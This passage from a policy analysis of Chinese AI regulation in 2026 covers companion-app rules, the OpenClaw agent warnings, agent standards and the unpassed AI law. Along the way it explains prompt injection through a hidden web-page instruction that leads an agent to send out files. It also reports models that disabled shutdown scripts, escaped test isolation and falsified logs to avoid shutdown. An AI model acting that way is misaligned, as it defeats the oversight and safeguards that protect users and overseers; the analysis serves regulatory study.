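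Two other changes make the rule less useful for advanced models. The draft required companies to set safety requirements from the design stage, but the final text starts at deployment. The CAC also deleted the definition of a provider, and Dong and Wang point out that neither version distinguishes the company that runs a companion app from the one that supplies the underlying model. They warn that this could either make model developers responsible for apps they do not control or leave gaps in their duties. Even if the rule is read to cover model developers, it would make them responsible for their models' effects on lonely users without requiring them to check whether the models can deceive testers.

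## AI agents in 2026: security warnings and the drive for adoption

The companion rules exempt work tools that have no continuous emotional interaction with the user. In early 2026 one kind of work tool, the AI agent, alarmed several Chinese agencies. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it act. The user sets a goal, and the model plans the steps. At each step it can open a file, run a program, visit a website or send a message, and it uses the result to choose the next step. An agent's mistakes can therefore go beyond a bad answer to deleting a folder or paying the wrong person.

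The security warnings were about OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that Chinese users call "lobster". Such agents need access to the user's files, accounts and programs to be useful, but that access also makes them risky on office computers.

### Subsidies and security warnings

Companies and local governments took up OpenClaw within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that China's biggest cloud providers, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu, adopted it or a variant of it. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to "one-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder. The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industry that used OpenClaw.

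These offers were in line with national policy. The AI Plus targets are over 70 percent adoption by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. They cover phones and other devices as well as agents, so meeting them does not require 90 percent of people to use an agent, but they give local officials a reason to show results quickly. The government's 2026 work report also called for agents to spread faster, according to Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026).

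The warnings came from both the "speed" and the "control" sides of the bureaucracy. AI Safety in China and Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) report the order in which they were issued.

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | MIIT's National Vulnerability Database | "Relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw |
| March 11 | The same database | "Six dos and six don'ts", including official updates, little exposure to the internet and minimal permissions |
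| Mid-March | CNCERT, under the CAC | Hidden instructions, misread requests, malicious plugins and known software flaws |
| About a week later | MSS | A "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation |

CNCERT's first concern, prompt injection, shows why agents are hard to secure. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the contents of a folder to an outside address. The model reads these instructions along with the rest of the page and may follow them, so an attacker can obtain the files without breaking into the computer.

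The authorities also tried to keep OpenClaw out of sensitive workplaces. heise online's *AI bot hype in China* reports that they advised government offices, state-owned enterprises and banks not to install it on work devices, and required employees who used it at work to report doing so. The central bank also warned the financial sector. Accounts differ on how strict the limits were. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* uses "bans" in its headline, but the article describes a warning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* refers to bans in several schools and in state-owned enterprises. Some employers probably prohibited it, but the evidence for a single national ban is weak.

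The OpenClaw episode revealed a conflict between the government's aims more clearly than one between ministries. MIIT promotes the industry, yet the first warning came from its own vulnerability database. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration under the NDRC, used the episode to argue that a good agent should be an "honest risk communicator". The advice on updates and permissions was also meant for people who would keep using the program. The sharpest contrast was between local officials who paid for new uses and central security bodies that worried about state data. Even these positions are compatible if private firms experiment while government offices wait.

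### From one program to agents in general

The agencies soon moved from warnings about OpenClaw to standards. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing the program, and on choosing a cloud service. On March 20 it announced WG9, its working group on AI safety, whose leaders come from several parts of the bureaucracy. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice chairs come from CNCERT, MIIT's institute CAICT, a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers have linked to the MSS.

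At the group's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later TC260 published six priorities for its AI safety work in 2026, including agent safety, risk grading, companion services and guardrails. Loss of control was not listed separately, although TC260 had proposed standards on it in January 2025.

TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents. According to AI Safety in China, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and pairs 11 threats with countermeasures. Most of the threats are near-term operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms that let people intervene, which suggests some concern about maintaining human control.

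The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. A general security framework comes first, and others would cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and grading applications by risk. The report is research and creates no duties, but it gives WG9 a work programme, as the governance framework did for TC260 in 2024.

### The policy document of May 2026

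On May 8, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as a way to carry out AI Plus, and Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) connects them to the 70 percent target. Such opinions guide officials and do not impose duties and penalties on companies as a ministry rule would.

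The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows what each of the three agencies could gain. The chapter on foundations comes before the one on security and supports models, software tools and standards, which suits MIIT. A later chapter promotes uses across the economy, in line with the NDRC's targets. The CAC gets a leading role in supervision. The chapter order and division of tasks are consistent with a bargain among the agencies, but also with a plain instruction to implement AI Plus safely. The MPS and the MSS did not sign, even though the document covers automated attacks and online fraud.

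The part closest to frontier risk is about which decisions an agent may make. The three agencies want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions the agent may make alone. For example, an agent might sort invoices alone, ask before paying one, and never sign a contract. The agencies want users to keep the right to know what the agent does and to have the final say over its actions. They also call for built-in limits on agents' behaviour and for tools that detect, block and reverse forbidden actions.

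Supervision depends on where people use the agent and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulator decide which uses to allow, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the document relies on companies' self-assessments, reports to regulators, platform rules, and industry self-regulation.

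This division saves effort on harmless products, but it works badly for very capable models. An agent that helps a hospital plan treatment would probably face filing and tests. A software company's office agent, built on the same model and given access to the company's source code and servers, could fall under the lighter regime. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the office agent may be the more dangerous of the two. Regulators could consider this under "potential impacts", but the document sets no threshold for a model's abilities.

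According to Geopolitechs, catastrophic risk is not the document's main concern. It reports that many Chinese experts think warnings about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can always restrict an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This is a serious argument against the most extreme scenarios, but it depends on the restrictions working. Those restrictions failed in the cases in version 3.0 of TC260's framework where models disabled shutdown scripts or broke out of isolation.

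### A mandatory standard

MIIT and the market regulator, which oversees national standards, also worked on connecting agents to one another. A series of seven standards, GB/Z 185-2026, covers how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and use tools. MIIT gave mostly industrial reasons, saying that agents from different makers do not work together well, which raises costs. But the identity codes would also help investigators trace an agent's actions to its operator. *The Agent's Architecture* (Ma, 2026) reports that the standards came out as guidance and that the one on identity codes will later become mandatory.

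The strongest planned instrument is a mandatory national standard called Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications. The newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026) reports in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* that the Standardisation Administration approved the project in July and put the CAC in charge. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with CNCERT and MIIT's China Electronics Standardization Institute. The drafters plan to turn general safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test. Regulators could then use the results for supervision and decisions about market access.

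| Text | Issuer | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guide on OpenClaw | TC260 | Draft, spring 2026 | Advisory |
| Report on agent security | TC260 | Published, spring 2026 | None |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Issued May 8, 2026 | Policy guidance |
| Interconnection standards, GB/Z 185-2026 | National standards authorities | Published June 2026 | Guidance; identity codes to become mandatory |
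| Security requirements for agents' use of tools and contact with other agents | TC260 | Draft, July 2026 | Advisory |
| Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications | Standardisation Administration, with the CAC in charge | Project approved, July 2026 | Binding once in effect |

MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) points out that such standards would extend Chinese regulation from content and training data to systems that act on their own. The approval came less than six months after the first warning about OpenClaw, whereas loss of control had been in TC260's framework since September 2024 without leading to a mandatory standard. The difference probably arose more because ordinary users had already lost files and several agencies already had a duty to protect data than because of the size of the danger.

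The planned standard covers only agents that companies offer to the public. That summer, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test and entered the systems of an open-source AI platform. In the People's Daily commentary *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, Meng Fanzhe (2026) named the planned standard as part of the right response to such dangers. But the standard would probably not cover the same accident at a Chinese developer, because a model in an internal test is not a public service. Meng also saw the incident as a reason to favour open models, because the platform's engineers had to use the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack when the safeguards of several closed models blocked the work.

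### Chen Yixin's ranking

In his September 2026 essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, ranked political security first among six AI risks and cyberattack second. Under the third, espionage and data leaks, he wrote that OpenClaw, which he called "lobster", and similar open-source agents had structural problems, because outsiders could take remote control of a device and users' sensitive information could leak. The finance portal JRJ reproduced the passage in *中国国家安全部部长* (2026).

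Chen therefore treated the agent as a way in for spies. His six headings don't cover agents that cause harm without an outside attacker, except in a remark under social governance that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. Six months earlier, his ministry's lobster manual had stressed misinformation. Both concerns are part of the ministry's established work, and there is no sign in the ranking that reports of models escaping from tests had changed its priorities.

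His proposals could still be useful for frontier risk. China Daily reports that he called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also wanted specific laws on AI research, development, and use. A law on research could apply to models before their release, which the Interim Measures cannot do. The article does not specify which agency would run the platform, a question that matters to the CAC.

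### Loss of control as a cybersecurity problem

Cybersecurity policy seems to be bringing a version of loss of control into Chinese regulatory instruments that carry more force, although regulators first encountered the idea elsewhere. The May document lists "loss of operational control" after data poisoning, privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities. People's Posts and Telecommunications News explains the need for the mandatory standard by citing loss of control over permissions and deviation from the user's intent, alongside data leaks and the misuse of tools.

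Some of these phrases may refer only to a hacker taking over an agent. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, was more explicit at an internet security conference in the summer. *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (Economic Daily, 2026) quotes him as warning that the risk had widened from "technical failure" to "decisions out of control", and that agents might act against human expectations with unpredictable results. He wanted stricter management of high-risk agents, with clear responsibilities from research to operation.

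Treating loss of control as a cybersecurity problem has the political advantage that Mertha described at Dujiangyan, because CNCERT, the police and the MSS can regulate a program that exceeds its permissions under their existing missions. The approach is also practical. Blocking an agent's access to a payment system prevents it from misusing that system, whether the cause is a hacker, a programming error or the model's own plan, and inspectors can check permissions and network isolation with today's methods.

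The approach works less well when the model itself undermines the safeguards. Many security measures depend on logs of what a program has done. Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something harmful. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. When an agent perceived that it might be shut down, it falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A Fudan University study found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. China Mobile is now leading work on the mandatory standard, so the drafters have good reason to require logs that the agent cannot alter.

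In October 2026, Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote about "out-of-bounds behaviour", in which a model exceeds its task or authority and gets around restrictions. In *AI越界警示*, Hu (2026) attributes this to malicious users, mistakes in setting up the environment, and models that find a forbidden route to their goal by themselves. CAICT reproduced the behaviour in its own tests under certain conditions, including unauthorised attacks on real systems by some frontier models.

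Hu thinks the incidents are too few to prove that AI is generally out of control, and rejects the idea that they show consciousness. The article mostly recommends cybersecurity measures: network isolation, minimal permissions, independent audits and human approval for important actions. Hu points out that a written instruction not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting the machine. Agencies can discuss these measures without settling what a model "wants", which could help them agree on rules.

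Permissions also address only part of the danger. They limit what a particular agent can do in a particular place, but they do not show whether the underlying model tends to deceive its supervisors, or how it would behave if a customer gave it wider access. They also do little to stop a person from using a model's advice to make a weapon, since the model can give that advice without exceeding its permissions. Hu acknowledges part of this gap. He calls for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and concedes that China's methods for assessing research-stage testing, high-risk autonomy and behaviour after deployment still need work.

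A week later, on November 4, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a voluntary convention on agents at the World Internet Conference. The May document had encouraged industry rules of this kind. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, including security defences and user protection, but also faster deployment in traditional industries. They do not include independent testing before release, which Hu had just recommended.

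## The AI law that has not been passed

Neither the voluntary convention on agents nor the ministry rules on generative AI, ethics and companions require developers to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. A statute from the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee could require such tests and also settle which agency supervises developers. The State Council first planned an AI law in 2023. In November 2026 China still had no national statute devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

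### The law in the legislative plans

Each year the State Council publishes a plan of the bills it intends to submit to the legislature. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* reports that in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, the government "quietly announced" that it would work towards an AI law. The plan listed the bill among drafts in preparation, so it set no deadline. Later plans first weakened the wording and then partly restored it.

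| Plan | Wording on AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | Preparing to submit a draft AI Law to the Standing Committee |
| State Council, 2024 | The same |
| State Council, 2025 | Advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI; no AI Law by name |
| State Council, May 2026 | Speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| NPC Standing Committee, May 2026 | "Relevant parties" to research and draft promptly; review as circumstances permit |

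The 2025 wording committed the government to very little, because legislation for healthy development could mean one large statute, a few amendments or more narrow rules. The 2026 wording added "comprehensive", which brought back the idea of a single framework but not the old title. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026) reports that the State Council also promised faster work on separate laws about data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, and network and supply-chain security. Drafters therefore have to divide their time between the comprehensive law and narrower ones in the same plan.

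The Standing Committee listed AI among its preparatory projects, which it may review if a draft is ready. It did not name the "relevant parties" or set a date.

Officials have since repeated the promise. In July 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said China would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Jiang said humans should direct AI, but also spoke of its effects on the economy, jobs and incomes.

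### The clause in the Cybersecurity Law

While the AI law made no visible progress, the legislature added AI provisions to a bill it was already considering, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reports that Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, announced the provisions on October 23, 2025, when the amendment was due for its second reading. The Standing Committee passed it on October 28.

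The clause became Article 20. It commits the state to support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to build infrastructure for training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improve ethical norms and to strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision. MLex's *China's top legislature plans AI safety framework in overhaul of Cybersecurity Law* (2025) fairly calls the proposal a framework, since every commitment in it belongs to the state. A developer therefore cannot break Article 20 by skipping a test or hiding an accident. The heavier fines in the same amendment apply to breaches of other duties.

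Article 20 does not divide this work among the ministries. The CAC and the police can cite its language on security supervision, MOST on research, MIIT on ethics and the NDRC on computing infrastructure. When agencies disagree about powers, the bargaining model predicts a clause that every agency can use. But Chinese legislators normally write general clauses this way, and only weeks passed between the bill's first and second readings, so the wording is weak evidence of a dispute.

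In practice the clause has served as a partial substitute for the AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told Legal Daily that the clause already provides a solid legal basis for reliable and controllable AI. It does give the state a legal basis to act, but it imposes no duty to keep a model under control.

### What the NDRC promised in November 2026

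On November 3, 2026, the NDRC held a press conference on new sources of economic growth. All the speakers came from the NDRC and the National Data Administration. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke about AI. The accounts by Caixin and Xinhua contain these commitments for the 2026–2030 plan period:

- to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, drawing on China's experience of governing AI so far;
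- to speed up laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI;
- to establish safety standards and ethical guidelines that cover the whole life cycle of AI;
- to support regulatory sandboxes for different fields;
- to coordinate government departments better and promote the mutual recognition of regulatory results.

The third commitment could matter most for frontier risk because a model's life cycle begins before release. If a company trains a model in January, lets its engineers use it from March and opens it to the public in September, the Interim Measures apply to the public service in September. A life-cycle standard could also require tests in January and March, when the model might already be able to find software flaws or escape its test environment. Wang said that safety should run through research and development, application and governance, according to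 China National Radio.

But Wang did not specify what the standards would test, whether companies would have to follow them, when in the five years they would appear, or which body would write them. TC260 and MIIT's institutes would normally do that work. As coordinator, the NDRC may be able to ask them for the standards, but TC260's chatbot test shows that a safety standard can leave out severe risks altogether.

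Most of the risks that Wang discussed in detail were social and economic. China National Radio lists job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence, along with special protection for minors and older people. Wang also wanted better ways to trace malicious use, which could help after a cyberattack. According to a Sina repost of the remarks, Wang mentioned this year's AI safety incidents around the world and said that a Chinese model had helped in the response to one of them. This was presumably GLM-5.2, which engineers used to investigate the OpenAI break-in. Wang took the incident as a lesson in international cooperation, including on warnings and vulnerability notices, and did not propose requiring Chinese developers to contain their own models.

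Phoenix's retelling of Bloomberg's coverage adds that developers and operators are to strengthen risk management and to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. Phoenix also reports that companies would get transition periods and guidance to ease compliance. If a law made disclosure compulsory, a company would have to report a model that escaped from a test even when nobody outside was hurt, which TC260's emergency guide does not clearly require.

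Mutual recognition would ease it further. One agency would accept another's assessment of a product instead of repeating the work. This makes sense when both agencies ask for the same documents, but it could do harm when their assessments check different things, a problem that the waiver in MIIT's ethics rules already creates.

### Who will write it

Nobody has publicly named the law's drafter. The NDRC is an obvious candidate because it has announced the law twice and reportedly coordinates AI policy, though an agency can announce a bill that another one writes. The Ministry of Justice normally reviews the bills that ministries prepare for the State Council, and in March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Caixin.

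The legislature could also organise the drafting itself. The Legislation Law allows this for important bills that are comprehensive or foundational, and Wang used both words. The match may be a coincidence, because officials often describe framework laws this way. If the Legislative Affairs Commission took over, the ministries would still send comments, but none of them would control the first draft.

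The choice of drafting agency probably matters a great deal for the content. In Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, the city's development and reform commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC, drafted an AI regulation in 2026. According to a report in 每日商报 (2026), the draft is about promoting industry, with support for computing power, one-person companies and robots, and has a separate chapter on open source, reportedly the first in the country. It would protect some providers of open data from liability, but it would also introduce graded safety assessments for open-source technology. A city's industrial law is an imperfect guide to a national one, but this draft suggests that a planning agency would put promoting industry first and could still include safety provisions.

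### The scholars' drafts

With no AI law passed, law professors have written their own drafts. These have no official status, though some of the professors advise the government. The drafts differ in how they would regulate the most capable models, and the most ambitious would also change who regulates AI.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published the first expert draft in August 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which DigiChina published in a translation organised by Concordia AI, would create a national AI office to oversee the field. The office would keep a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI, and companies would need its permission to develop or offer anything on the list. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, would also need a yearly independent report on social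 responsibility.

A second version followed in April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of this version came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and that they combined the negative list with record-keeping. Only systems that pose the listed dangers would need permission, and other systems would need a filing.

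The new office is the part ministries would have most reason to resist. It could take over filing from the CAC, ethics review from MIIT and coordination from the NDRC. But an agency that expected to host the office might support it, as the CAC once gained from a similar arrangement for the internet. The office might be the first body clearly responsible for frontier risk, though it might also inherit the staff and habits of whichever agency hosted it.

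Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led another group, whose draft appeared in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) highlights the draft's special rules for "critical AI". This category includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's basic rights, and foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. A large enough general-purpose model would therefore qualify on size alone, whatever its owner planned to do with it. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 applies similar thresholds only to exports.

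A careful law would probably need both approaches, because they would catch different companies. A negative list works well for a known danger, such as a system built to design toxins, but the drafters have to foresee the danger. A size threshold catches a large model whose abilities nobody has yet measured, but it misses a small model trained to do one harmful task very well.

The Zhang group also offered developers a lot in return. According to the introduction to the translation of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, companies could train on copyrighted material in most cases, and content made with AI's help would be protected as intellectual property. A law gives drafters more to trade than a ministry rule does, because it can change rights that no single ministry controls. In principle, a developer might accept safety tests in exchange for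 clear rights to its training data.

Zhejiang University's draft, from September 2026, is closer to the everyday problems of companies and users. Red Star News reports that its drafters spent nearly six months cutting it from 174 articles to 99, in eight chapters. Scholars told Caixin that it responds to firms' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small businesses. The university issued version 2.0 on November 7, six weeks after the first. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) uses examples to present version 2.0's new rules on agents, such as whether a user must pay for the wrong meal an agent orders, whether asking an agent to transfer money gives it legal power to act for the user, and whether an agent may enter another company's app when the user agrees but the app's owner refuses.

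These are sensible questions for a civil law on AI, and they will affect far more people than a rule on pathogens. They also reflect a shift in the debate since 2023. The early CASS draft started by requiring permits for dangerous systems, while public discussion of the Zhejiang draft is largely about liability and lighter procedures.

### Arguments for waiting and for legislating

In April 2026, articles in state media still said conditions were not ripe for a comprehensive law. Zhi explained this position most fully to Legal Daily in July, after the plans had changed, arguing that China should first pass narrow rules on urgent problems and write a unified law once it has enough experience. In Zhi's view, the narrow rules have worked, and industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them would be reduced to empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local laws can test ideas.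 The magazine Outlook similarly describes local AI laws as early tests for later national rules on AI safety.

Zhi's point about empty principles is strong, because Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is a fair example of what Zhi fears. But Zhi's conditions for ending the wait are hard to apply. Legislators would need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing supervision works. AI changes so quickly that somebody could argue in any year that legislators do not yet understand it.

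Several experts interviewed for Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) raised the Collingridge dilemma: governments can easily control a technology early on, but by the time they know what it will do, it has become hard to control. Waiting is tolerable for deepfakes, because regulators can learn from the first thousand cases. But with a model that could help cause an epidemic, the first case might be a disaster. The argument for learning by experience is therefore much weaker for frontier risk than for most of what Chinese AI rules cover.

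The same newspaper also makes the case against leaving AI to the ministries. When each department legislates for its own field, risks that cross several fields are left uncovered. For example, no ministry's rule directly addresses a model that escapes from an internal test.

A rule's legal rank also matters. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, told the newspaper that courts may use the Interim Measures when assessing a company's duty of care, but not as a direct basis for deciding copyright claims. Zhi favours narrow rules first but would eventually move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher law to give them more authority, so the disagreement is largely about timing.

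Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University's law school, wants the law to focus on a framework that identifies the values everyone in the industry must respect and sets out who decides each question, and by what procedure. This might avoid the problem Zhi raises, that detailed provisions soon go out of date. It would also force the legislature to settle the questions of power that ministries can leave vague in a joint rule. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, list the unclear choice of regulator as one of five main problems of Chinese AI legislation, and propose a system shared between the central and local governments.

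### Deadlock, caution or preference

A deadlock between agencies would explain why the law disappeared from the 2025 plan. Agencies have more at stake in a statute than in a ministry rule, because a statute could fix their roles for decades. The Standing Committee's reference to unnamed "relevant parties" and the NDRC's call for better coordination are consistent with a deadlock, but equally consistent with ordinary caution. The evidence is all indirect, and there are reasons to doubt this explanation. The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the police agreed on the companion rules in less than four months. Drafters could also have avoided a dispute over roles by listing several departments and leaving each its existing powers, as they did in the Interim Measures.

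There is better evidence for the fear of slowing industry. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes, from face-swapping to self-driving cars. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told state television that the most debated point during the drafting was whether rules would obstruct technology and industry. The court made liability depend on fault. According to Shen, it also shielded open-source developers, partly because they cannot control what happens to their work after release. The court thus put development ahead of a safety concern raised in TC260's governance framework, which treats the same lack of control as the central danger of open models.

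Still, caution about harming industry cannot fully explain why there is no law. Officials kept writing binding rules while the law was off the agenda, and some of these cost companies a lot, as the closure of popular companion services showed. A law could also help industry by replacing overlapping procedures with a single one, which is much of the Zhejiang draft's purpose. Fear of harming companies is therefore at least as good a reason to pass a mild law as to pass none.

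A preference for narrow rules explains more of the record, including why ministries regulated labels, companions and agents one after another and why the legislature added a clause to an existing statute. Zhi describes this as China's deliberate path, but the preference was hardly settled. The State Council listed an AI law in 2023 and 2024, when most of the narrow rules did not yet exist, and asked for faster comprehensive legislation again in 2026. Scholars did not all share the preference either. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) includes a statement by its editors that faster legislation had become the mainstream academic view, although its aims and contents remained in dispute. Contributors to the symposium included Zhang Linghan, and Cheng Ying of MIIT's institute CAICT.

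Officials most likely came to prefer narrow rules around 2025 because these were quicker and less risky for industry, and began to change their minds in the spring of 2026. Disagreement over who would be in charge may have made the choice easier, but the choice can be explained without it. If agencies were deadlocked, the conflict should become more visible now that somebody has to write a text. An early sign would be a draft that gives frontier developers clear duties but identifies the responsible authority only as "relevant departments".
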